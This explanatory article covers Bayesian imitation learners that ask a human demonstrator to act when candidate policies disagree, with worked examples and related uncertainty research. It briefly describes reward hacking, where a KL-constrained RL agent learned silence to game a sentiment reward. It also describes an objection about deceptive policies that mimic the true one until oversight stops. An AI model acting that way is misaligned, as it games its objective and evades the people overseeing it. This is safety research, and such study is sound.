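# Bayesian imitators that ask the human demonstrator when they are uncertain

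## Why would an AI that imitates a person need to ask for help?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task, such as driving a car, steering a robot arm or answering clients, by copying a person who already does it. The program records what she saw and what she did, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces her choices. Most such programs act without her once they have learned, but some ask her to make a decision when the record leaves it unclear what she would do, and add her answer to their data.

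In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed a theory of a program that imitates a person and asks her for help, covering almost any person and almost any surroundings. Their learner is Bayesian. It keeps many candidate models of the person, weights them by how well they fit her past choices, and asks her when plausible models disagree. The need to ask requires some explanation, because the learner could instead record more of her behavior before it starts.

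The person is called the demonstrator and the program is called the imitator. At each time step, one of them chooses an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the two of them, returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, including who chose each action. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action after each possible history. For example, after three emails from a client, a sales representative's policy might give probability 0.7 to proposing a call and 0.3 to sending a price list. A query is a step at which the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action.

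Many theories of learning compress the past into a small "state" that recurs. Cohen and colleagues instead let a policy depend on the whole history, so the person's habits and surroundings can change over time, and no situation has to occur twice.

### How one mistake leads to the next

The simplest way to imitate a person is behaviour cloning, which means recording the demonstrator, fitting a policy to the recording, and letting the policy run. A careful driver stays in her lane, so hours of her driving contain almost no examples of steering back from the verge. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the verge, where it has few examples to copy. Its next action is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car further from anything in the recording. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements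 in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation back to Pomerleau's work of 1988. Ordinary pattern recognition does not have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the damage from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the length of the task. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε in situations drawn from the demonstrator's own behaviour, and each of the task's T steps carries a penalty of at most one unit, then the imitator's total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can come at any of T steps, with probability about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10 units, and doubling the length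 of the task quadruples it.

This ceiling is a worst case, but real examples come near it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem from Kääriäinen in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. Their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in those 100 steps, compared with 0.1 for a predictor that always receives the correct previous output.

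The same paper introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation). The learner acts using its current policy, the demonstrator labels the situations it reached with the actions she would have taken, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. The training data then includes situations that result from the learner's own errors, which recordings of good driving would not contain. If ε now stands for the error rate on the learner's own situations, the extra cost falls to at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If she can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. But u can be as large as T when one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, and the advantage over plain copying then disappears.

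In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that an imitator's error does not always grow quadratically with the length of the task. In some settings it need not grow at all if the imitator uses behaviour cloning with log loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's actual choice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), who recount this result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that it does not carry over to continuous actions such as a robot's motor commands. With such actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the demonstrator is simple.

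Compounding error is still a problem in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it in robots, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes it in agents built on language models. Both papers discuss DAgger as a remedy.

### Environments that do not restart

Cohen and colleagues point out that the earlier formal work assumes the learner practises on repeated episodes of fixed length, each of which starts afresh. A driving program operates in this kind of restarting environment if it gets a new car every time it crashes or becomes hopelessly lost, but not if it has only one car.

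If engineers can simulate the road accurately enough, the program can crash in the simulation instead, and the existing theory applies. Simulation doesn't work for the paper's other example, a sales representative at a software company who emails possible clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulator could cover everything that different clients will need.

Without restarts, much of the earlier theory no longer applies. T was the length of an episode, but a single unbroken life has no episodes, so even a small fixed error rate per step adds up without limit. Training can no longer be separated from deployment either, because the situations of the tenth year may look nothing like those of the first. A teacher in a restarting environment can let a run fail and then label what the learner should have done, but with only one car, she has to correct the learner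 before it crashes. The imitator therefore has to recognise for itself, while acting, that it does not know what the demonstrator would do. Cohen and colleagues use Bayesian methods for this.

### Keeping many candidate policies

The imitator begins with a set of candidate policies, any of which might be the demonstrator's. The set can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate gets a positive prior weight, which is its probability before any data, and the weights sum to 1. For example, the first candidate might get 1/2, the next 1/4 and the next 1/8. One of the paper's examples uses every program that computes a policy in linear time, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The prior weight of the true demonstrator policy is called w.

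Bayes' rule then revises the weights. Each time the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave her action, then rescales the results to sum to 1 to get the posterior weights. Suppose two candidates start at 1/2 each, and one gives a probability of 0.9 that she brakes at an amber light, while the other gives 0.3. After she brakes once, the posterior weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and after she brakes again, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Because people act with some randomness, the imitator can't rule out a policy after one poor prediction, as it could if the demonstrator always did the same thing in the same situation.

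All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true policy is among the candidates. Realizability fails if, for example, the demonstrator brakes at 60 per cent of amber lights but the only candidate policies brake at 90 or 30 per cent. After enough lights, the imitator gives nearly all its weight to the 30 per cent policy, and is confident but wrong. The same problem may cause some of the compounding error in ordinary behaviour cloning. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that cloned policies for simulated bodies did markedly worse on longer tasks, whereas earlier experiments whose model class contained the right policy had found little such effect. Based on this contrast, the paper suggests that the decline on longer tasks comes more from a badly chosen model class than from a shortage of data.

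To measure how far one distribution lies from another, the theory uses the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy). It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to an outcome, averaged under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

If braking has probability 0.9 under P and 0.3 under Q, the divergence is 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or about 0.79. Swapping P and Q gives about 1.03, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, and it is infinite when an outcome possible under P has probability zero under Q.

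### What watching guarantees, and why acting is harder

For a learner that only watches, this scheme works remarkably well. Hutter, in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, proved in 2001 that its total error over an unlimited future has a fixed ceiling. The learner predicts with the Bayesian mixture ξ, the average of all the candidates in proportion to their weights. Let μ be the true distribution and w its prior weight. Since μ is one of the terms in the average, and the other terms cannot be negative, every possible sequence satisfies

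ξ(sequence) ≥ w · μ(sequence)

It follows that ln(μ/ξ) never exceeds ln(1/w). The average of ln(μ/ξ) under μ is the KL divergence between truth and mixture over the whole sequence, and it splits exactly into a sum of expected divergences, one for each step. At each step the squared difference between the predicted and the true probabilities is no larger than the divergence. Hence

total expected squared error ≤ ln(1/w)

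If the true distribution starts with a prior weight of one in a million, the predictor's errors sum to at most 13.8 over all time. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. With a million equally weighted candidates and a sequence that involves no chance, the predictor guesses wrong at most 27 times, and for some sets of about that many candidates it does make about 20 wrong guesses.

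An imitator that has watched until its predictions are good may still predict badly once it acts, because the theorem averages its error over sequences that the true source generates. The driver in the earlier example never touches the verge, so her driving gives no evidence between two candidates that agree everywhere in the lane but differ on the verge, where one steers gently back and the other brakes hard. Their relative weights stay the same however long the imitator watches. The bound still holds, because it counts only errors on roads that she travels. If the imitator drifts onto the verge, it has only its prior to choose between the two.

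The imitator can't get the missing evidence by acting, because it learns about the demonstrator's policy only from the steps at which she drives. A careless design makes this worse by updating on the imitator's own actions as though she had chosen them. If the imitator happens to brake hard on the verge, the hard-braking candidate gains weight for no reason, and the imitator brakes harder next time. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses such "self-delusions" in sequence models. In one of its examples, a model generates the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then treats that sentence as evidence about the menu. An imitator can avoid this error by treating its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues do this by updating the posterior only on the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action.

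Errors also have different consequences for an imitator than for a forecaster. A weather forecaster who mistakenly takes an umbrella on a dry day does not alter tomorrow's weather, and Hutter's theorems cover this kind of case. A total of at most 13.8 units of error over a lifetime is small for a forecaster, but an imitator driving its only car could wreck it with a small fraction of that error at the wrong moment. Hutter noted in the same paper that he had already developed a full model of an agent whose actions influence its environment, but that loss bounds for it had "yet to be proven".

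### From universal prediction to the imitator

The mathematics comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference, published in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the theory as combining two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's preference for the simplest. Solomonoff kept every computable hypothesis and gave more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can calculate the resulting predictions exactly, but it is possible to prove things about them. Hutter's 1999 paper *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* reports that Solomonoff's first error bound came 14 years after the theory. It limits the total squared error by the complexity of the true distribution, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The ln(1/w) theorem of 2001 extends this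 bound to any countable set of candidate hypotheses, including sets small enough for a computer to handle, and to any choice of prior weights.

In a 2000 technical report, Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealised agent that plans for reward in an unknown environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious version of this kind of agent. It plans for the worst case among its most credible models of the world, and it can defer to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

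*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which circulated in 2021 and was published in a journal in 2022, removes the reward. An imitator only needs to learn how the demonstrator responds to the world, not how the world works, so the candidate models are now models of her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda kept the earlier method of relying on the most cautious of several high-weight models, and applied it to the probability that she would take a given action. They also proved a stronger result about asking for help. Cohen and Hutter had shown that the 2020 agent's probability of deferring goes to zero in the limit, but not how fast. For the imitator, the three proved an explicit finite bound on the expected sum of the cubes of its query probabilities.

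## How does the imitator choose between acting and asking?

At each time step, Cohen and colleagues' imitator makes one random draw to determine whether it takes a particular action or asks the demonstrator to act instead. It computes the probabilities for this draw from the candidate policies that best fit the demonstrator's past choices. It almost always acts when those policies nearly agree, and asks more often the more they disagree.

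### The rule, step by step

The imitator first updates its weights by Bayes' rule:

posterior weight of π ∝ prior weight of π × ∏ π(her action | history before it)

The product runs only over the steps at which the demonstrator acted, which protects the imitator from the self-delusions that *Shaking the foundations* describes.

The imitator then ranks the policies by posterior weight, from highest to lowest, and forms the top set. The policy ranked n-th belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of all policies ranked at or above it, including its own:

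wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The designers choose the threshold α, a number between 0 and 1. The highest-ranked policy always qualifies, even if there are so many candidates that its weight is tiny, so the top set is never empty. The set has at most 1/α members, because the n-th ranked policy has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n policies. With α = 0.1, that is at most ten policies, even if the list of candidates is infinite.

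For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These minimum probabilities add up to 1 only if the policies in the top set agree exactly. Otherwise they fall short of 1, and the shortfall is the query probability θ:

θ = 1 − Σ min π(action | history)

The sum is over the actions, and each minimum is over the top set. If the draw lands in this leftover part, the demonstrator chooses the action, and the imitator uses her choice to update the weights.

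### An example with three policies

Suppose a car can turn left (L) or right (R), and the imitator has three candidate policies. The policies have posterior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and they assign L probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, respectively.

If α is 0.1, the first policy qualifies automatically. The second has 0.25 of the 0.95 held by the first two, or about 0.26, so it qualifies too. The third has only 0.05, which is below α, so it is excluded. Among the two remaining policies, the lowest probability of L is 0.6 and the lowest probability of R is 0.1. The imitator therefore turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3.

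If α is 0.04 instead, the third policy's share of 0.05 is large enough to admit it to the top set. The lowest probability of L falls to 0.1, the lowest probability of R stays at 0.1, and the query probability rises to 0.8. With only two actions, the query probability is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that policies in the top set assign to L.

The demonstrator's answers change the weights. Assume the policies give the same probabilities at the next step. If she turns left when asked, the weights become about 0.80, 0.19 and 0.006. The third policy then drops out of the top set even at α = 0.04, where the query probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If she turns right, the weights become about 0.33, 0.47 and 0.21. The second policy now leads, and the third enters the top set even at α = 0.1, where the query probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8. A policy that has dropped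 out can therefore return, as long as the imitator keeps asking.

### Why the minimum?

There are two more obvious ways to use the same weights. The imitator could follow the single policy with the highest posterior weight, or it could average all the policies in proportion to their weights, as Hutter's predictor does. In the example, the rules give these probabilities:

| Rule | Turns left | Turns right | Asks |
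|---|---|---|---|
| Best single policy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Posterior average | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0 |
| Minimum, α = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Minimum, α = 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first two rules never produce a query, because their probabilities always add up to 1. They can also make an action much more likely than the demonstrator would. If the second policy is true, she turns left 60 per cent of the time, but the best single policy turns left 90 per cent of the time and the average does so 78.5 per cent of the time. If the first policy is true, the average turns right more than twice as often as she does.

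As long as the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the true policy does. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives the action, and the true policy's probability is among those compared. This holds for every action, and the imitator doesn't need to know which policy in the set is the true one. In Cohen and colleagues' travel-agency simulation, for example, the top policies gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.111 to 0.444. The imitator made that recommendation with probability 0.111, half the true value of 0.222.

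This guarantee covers only the actions the imitator takes itself. When the imitator asks, the demonstrator acts, and this adds to the total probability of an action. If the second policy is true and α is 0.1, the car turns left with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.6 if she always drove. The total is at most 1 + θ times her own probability, here 1.3 times, so the excess shrinks as queries become rarer.

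Bengio, Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument about predicting harm in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote, the majority can overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate is never below the correct member's. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any of its models assigns to the demonstrator taking an action, because it has to avoid actions she would not take.

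The average has another weakness in unfamiliar situations. If even one candidate policy gives positive probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, the average does too. The minimum gives that action probability zero as long as the true policy is in the top set. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a Bayesian imitator in a new setting has to give real weight to many things the demonstrator would never do, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.

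How much this matters depends on what the system does with the average. If it samples actions from the average, improbable actions stay improbable. The danger is greater when a second program searches for reward and only has to stay close to the imitator in KL divergence, because it can find improbable actions that earn high reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested this with the language model Mixtral, which is not explicitly Bayesian but learned by predicting text. They trained an agent to play a teacher, rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and capped its total KL divergence from Mixtral.

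With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Even with a budget of 10, it used nearly all of it to move towards silence. A budget of 10 is roughly enough to force a behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and according to the paper, probably an even smaller share of real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The experiment supports the claim that an agent seeking reward can exploit improbable behaviour in an ordinary predictive model. It doesn't test the minimum rule, which the paper proposes as a remedy on mathematical grounds. Since the minimum never exceeds the demonstrator's probability, an agent that stays within a given divergence of the minimum also stays within that divergence of the demonstrator.

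A learner could also choose something between the minimum and the average. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines the outputs of several AI models when some of them may be unsafe. The designers assume that s of the models are safe. In a single round, the algorithm produces each possible answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, and it abstains with the remaining probability.

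For the three driving policies, setting s to 1 is the same as taking the minimum with all three in the top set, so the algorithm abstains with probability 0.8. Setting s to 2 gives L a probability of 0.35 and R a probability of 0.25, and the probability of abstaining falls to 0.4. Setting s to 3 gives a plain average, with no abstention. But the algorithm's safety guarantee is relative to the average risk of the s safest models, so a higher s helps only if that many models are safe. Only one candidate is guaranteed to be the demonstrator, which corresponds to s = 1.

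The drawback of using the minimum is that one policy that disagrees with the others can block action. Kalai and colleagues note that with s = 1 a single adversarial model can force their algorithm to abstain. In the driving example, adding a policy with only 5 per cent of the weight to the top set raises the query probability from 0.3 to 0.8. The imitator can learn from the resulting queries, since a policy that disagrees with the demonstrator tends to lose weight each time she answers.

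### Can the true policy drop out?

The protection from the minimum lasts only while the true policy is in the top set. An unlucky run of answers can push it out, because the demonstrator acts with some randomness and may for a while behave more like another policy than like her own. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues limits the probability that this ever happens:

P(the true policy is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

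If α is a hundredth of the true policy's prior weight w, that policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 0.99. The theorem assumes realizability, but the environment doesn't have to be simple or repeat itself.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. This inverse stays the same when the imitator acts, because the weights do not change. When the demonstrator acts, it can rise or fall, but it does not rise on average.

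In the example, suppose the second policy is true and has weight 0.25, so the quantity starts at 4. She turns left with probability 0.6, which raises it to about 5.23, and right with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 2.15. The average of the two outcomes, 0.6 × 5.23 + 0.4 × 2.15, is 4 again.

Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. If it can't be negative, its chance of ever reaching a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. For example, a gambler who starts with £4, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 40 per cent chance of ever holding £10. The true policy's inverse weight starts at 1/w, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. As long as it stays below 1/α, the true policy's weight is above α. All the weights sum to 1, so the true policy then also has more than α of the combined weight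 of the policies ranked at or above it, which puts it in the top set.

If the true policy drops out, the error can be permanent. In an example with prior weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the second policy is true and the three policies keep giving the same probabilities. With α = 0.1, by the theorem, the chance that the true policy ever drops out is at most 40 per cent. This happens, for instance, if her first three answers are all L, which has a probability of about 22 per cent. The second policy's share then falls just below 0.1, leaving only the first policy in the top set.

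With only one policy left, there is no disagreement, so the query probability becomes zero. The imitator gets no more answers, its weights never change again, and it turns left 90 per cent of the time when the demonstrator would do so 60 per cent of the time. With α = 0.04, her policy would drop out at the start only after six L answers in a row, which has a probability of less than 5 per cent. The total chance that her policy drops out, over every possible run of answers, is then at most 16 per cent.

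A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post that presented the paper, objected that many deceptive policies could have larger prior weights than the true policy. These would copy the true policy's predictions exactly until the imitator stopped consulting the demonstrator, then all change their behaviour at once. Cohen replied that this can't happen if α is low enough, because the inverse weight of the true policy does not increase in expectation.

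A policy can't gain weight relative to the true policy by copying it, since Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. Copies can keep the true policy out of the top set only if their prior weights are already large enough to do so. Suppose the true policy starts with weight 0.001 and 99 copies start with 0.01 each. The true policy starts outside the top set if α = 0.01, but if α = 0.0001 it starts inside and copying can't remove it. The reply therefore answers the objection only if the designers have chosen a small enough α.

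### Setting α without knowing w

A smaller α makes the imitator less likely to exclude the true policy, but it also admits more policies whose disagreement can trigger a query. The finite bound on queries scales as α⁻³, so dividing α by ten multiplies the bound by a thousand. Cohen and colleagues recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below w.

The designers have to estimate w, the prior weight of the demonstrator's own policy, because they don't know which candidate is that policy. If they did, they could run it and would not need an imitator. The paper offers no general method for estimating w because the answer depends on the prior.

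The choice of α can be very sensitive to errors in estimating program length when the prior is based on that length. Suppose each extra bit halves a program's weight, and the designers guess that the demonstrator's policy requires a 1,000-bit program. Ignoring a constant factor, they take w to be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and set α to 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰, which would limit the chance of losing the true policy to about one in a thousand. If the program actually requires 1,010 bits, α equals w and the theorem provides no guarantee. If it requires only 990 bits, α is about a thousand times smaller than necessary, and the bound on queries is about a billion times larger. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues see no clear criteria for choosing one.

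### Computable but not practical

The same kind of prior can make the imitator computable. Cohen and colleagues let the candidates be linear-time programs, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input. A computer can then find the top set with a finite search, even though there are infinitely many programs. Before rescaling, a program's weight can never rise above its prior weight. So once the computer has found one program that fits the record fairly well, it can ignore every program whose prior weight is less than α times that program's current weight.

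The search is finite but too long to carry out. If the best program known has 1,000 bits and α is one in a thousand, the computer has to consider programs of up to about 1,010 bits before it has any data, and there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of those.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe the imitator as intractable and call a practical approximation an open question. They consider one possible step forward to be an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models that stand in for the top set. But if a mistake could be catastrophic, they would want good reason to believe that the ensemble includes every kind of policy still plausible given the evidence. Using the minimum probability across the models protects against an action only if at least one model gives that action a low probability. If every model makes the same mistake, their predictions match and the imitator acts without asking.

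## Which kind of uncertainty should trigger a question?

Some people stay unpredictable even to an observer who knows them perfectly. In Cohen and colleagues' travel-agency simulation, the demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients by setting four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She sets some features partly at random because clients want variety. For one client, two features never change and the other two vary from night to night. An observer who knew her exact probabilities would still guess all four features correctly only 44 per cent of the time.

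An imitator that asked whenever it could not predict the demonstrator's next choice would refer every one of this client's requests to her. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asked an average of 487 times in runs of 32,768 steps. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, so it made about 96 per cent of the recommendations itself, even though her choices were as random at the end as at the start.

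Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. More answers from the demonstrator can remove only epistemic uncertainty, so the imitator can learn by asking only when it has uncertainty of that kind.

### One prediction, two states of knowledge

Suppose an imitator reaches a fork in the road. In one version of the story it has a single candidate policy, which turns left half the time. In another version it has two equally weighted candidates: a left-leaning policy that turns left with probability 0.9, and a right-leaning policy that turns left with probability 0.1. The average prediction is 50/50 either way. The usual measure of how unpredictable a choice is, its entropy, is therefore the same too:

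H = −Σ p log₂ p

A 50/50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 choice has about 0.47 bits, and a certain choice has none.

The demonstrator's answer changes the imitator's predictions in only one of these versions. With the single 50/50 policy, the predicted probability of a left turn stays at 0.5 whichever way she turns. With the two leaning policies, a left turn raises the weight of the left-leaning policy from 0.5 to 0.9 and the predicted probability of another left turn at the same fork from 0.5 to 0.82.

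Mutual information captures this difference. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each policy's prediction)

For the single policy this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the two leaning policies it is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits, which is also the expected fall in the entropy of the weights. The weights start at 50/50 (1 bit) and end at 90/10 or 10/90 (0.47 bits).

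The query probability θ also differs between the two versions. It is 0 for the single policy. It is 0.8 for the two leaning policies, because the lowest probability either one assigns to each turn is 0.1.

### What each trigger misses

Many systems use a simpler measure of disagreement, the variance of the predicted probability across an ensemble of models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning" (2026)* splits the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome into this variance between models and the average variance within each model. For the two leaning policies, the total of 0.25 is made up of 0.16 between models and 0.09 within them. For the single policy, all 0.25 is within the model.

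A third example shows where the measures of disagreement differ. At a flashing warning light, a policy with 99 per cent of the weight drives on with probability 0.99, while another with 1 per cent of the weight stops with probability 0.99. With α set to 0.001, both policies are in the top set.

| Situation | Entropy of average | Mutual information | Variance | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, one 50/50 policy | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
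| Fork, two leaning policies | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Warning light | 0.14 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.01 | 0.98 |

**Entropy** doesn't distinguish between the two forks. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, studied the resulting failure in active learning, where a learner chooses which examples a person should label. A learner that picks the examples with the highest entropy keeps choosing ones with noisy labels, because the noise never goes away. They proposed picking the examples with the highest mutual information instead, a method they called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). They also made mutual information easier to compute by writing it in terms of predictions. The older form, in terms of the weights, required a new Bayesian update for every possible answer to every possible question.

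One of Houlsby and colleagues' artificial datasets had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. The entropy method did poorly on it, and so did a committee of models that voted on each label. Voting ignores how confident each model is. Models that give probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote although they almost agree, while models at 0.55 and 0.95 vote the same way. Across all the classification datasets, BALD needed the fewest labels on average, but entropy did equally well on many of the real ones. Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. A human demonstrator whose choices vary is more like the noisy dataset.

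**Mutual information and variance** weight each policy by its probability, so a policy with low probability barely affects them, even when it disagrees sharply with the rest. At the warning light, mutual information is only about 0.06 bits. It would be about the same for two equally weighted policies that drive on with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36, although those policies disagree much less. An imitator that asked only above 0.1 bits would not ask at the warning light and would almost always drive on, which is bad if the stopping policy is the demonstrator's.

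With θ as the trigger, the imitator asks 98 per cent of the time, and the question takes the demonstrator little effort to answer. If she stops, the two policies end up with equal weight. If she drives on, the weight of the stopping policy falls to about 0.0001, which puts it outside the top set, and the imitator doesn't need to ask about it again unless she later does something the imitator considered unlikely.

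*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning (2023)* describes another drawback of BALD, which is that it rewards information about the model's parameters even when they don't affect any prediction that matters. For example, a question could settle which of two driving policies is right even though, outside the situation asked about, they differ only on roads the car will never take. This drawback matters less for an imitator than for a learner that picks examples from a pool, because the imitator can only ask about its current situation, where it needs to act anyway.

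**Lack of overlap**, which θ measures, has the opposite fault to an average. It disregards how much weight each policy in the top set has, and ignores all other policies. At α = 0.02, θ is zero at the warning light.

θ can also be high when no two policies differ much. For example, three policies at a three-way junction might each split their probability equally between two actions: left and straight on for the first, straight on and right for the second, and right and left for the third. Any two policies overlap by half, but each action has probability zero under one of the three, so θ is 1 and the imitator always asks. The mutual information is 0.58 bits out of a possible 1.58.

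None of the four triggers depends on how much is at stake. If two policies differ only on whether an email should begin with "Hello" or "Dear", all three measures of disagreement can be as high as if the policies differed on whether to offer a refund.

### Estimating ignorance in a trained network

These calculations need an explicit list of policies with weights, but a trained neural network usually supplies only one set of probabilities, like the 50/50 at the fork. Engineers can instead measure how much the networks in an ensemble disagree, but this misses any mistake that all the networks share.

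Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to get the missing information from a single network. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the network to predict both, letting it see the first answer before it predicts the second. A student who doesn't know the answer can improve her guess by looking at a neighbour's paper, but an expert gains nothing from it. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty about an answer y is

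V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again, after seeing y) − p(y)]

At the fork with two leaning policies, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which equals the variance between the policies. With the single 50/50 policy, seeing one answer doesn't help predict the other, so V is zero. The network recovers this variance without a list of candidate policies.

Johnson and colleagues proved that V equals the network's expected squared error if its predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that pairs it gives a 20 per cent probability occur 20 per cent of the time. They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small images. More than 50 people had labelled each image, so the true spread of human answers was known. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014, but the true figure was 0.053. On a harder version, with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the true error rose to 0.148 and the ensemble's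 estimate stayed at 0.014. The better of two pair-trained networks estimated its error at 0.054 when the true figure was 0.052, and at 0.153 on the harder version, when the true figure was 0.150.

They also trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. A statement could be that a digit was six, that it was even, or how it was spelled, so the model's wording varied even for digits it had learned. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, "That's the number six" became about three and a half times as likely after the model was shown the same statement as another person's answer. The model's confidence in the statement is the inverse of that ratio, 0.29. Statements were generally false a little less often than the confidence scores implied. For some statements the confidence was above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. Statements that scored slightly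 above 1 were usually correct, but in rare cases the score reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the statement was garbled.

The test closest to imitation used a simulated frozen lake with one unsafe patch that moved between episodes. The expert demonstrators always knew where the patch was and took shortcuts around it, but the imitator could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would learn to cross at random when the patch was hidden. Johnson and colleagues trained the imitator on pairs of expert routes that shared the same patch, and rejected any route whose confidence was more than 0.05 away from 1. The imitator then avoided the lake when the patch was hidden.

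The method's main drawback is that it needs two answers for the same history. An imitator in an environment that never restarts sees each history once, and the demonstrator normally answers once. Asking two people instead would change what the network learns, because differences between them would count as randomness in the behaviour.

More recent work on language models shows that simpler estimates often fail. A common approach is to ask a model the same question several times and treat varied answers as a sign of ignorance. But some questions have more than one correct answer. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on the country. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification (2026)* describes a 2025 proof that methods based on repeated answers or on ensembles are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty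 is zero. The same 2025 work found that these methods performed little better than chance on ambiguous questions. Min and colleagues found ambiguity in 56 per cent of the test questions in a collection of real Google queries.

*From Answers to Interpretations (2026)* argues that varied answers are a poor measure of ambiguity because they also reflect what the model doesn't know. It proposes generating possible interpretations of the question without answering it, and reports that this detects ambiguity better and more efficiently. An imitator could use a similar method to discount uncertainty that comes from an unclear request, although an unclear request may itself be a good reason to ask the client. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation (2026)* tries to measure ignorance directly with less computation, using draft models instead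 of repeated runs of a large model.

### Is there a real line between the two kinds?

Several recent papers argue that these estimators fail partly because the distinction is unstable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs (2025)* uses the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the result as pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance, which would make the same uncertainty epistemic. A demonstrator's behaviour can change category in the same way. If she brakes at amber lights except when a lorry is close behind, her braking looks random to an imitator without a rear camera but predictable to an imitator with one.

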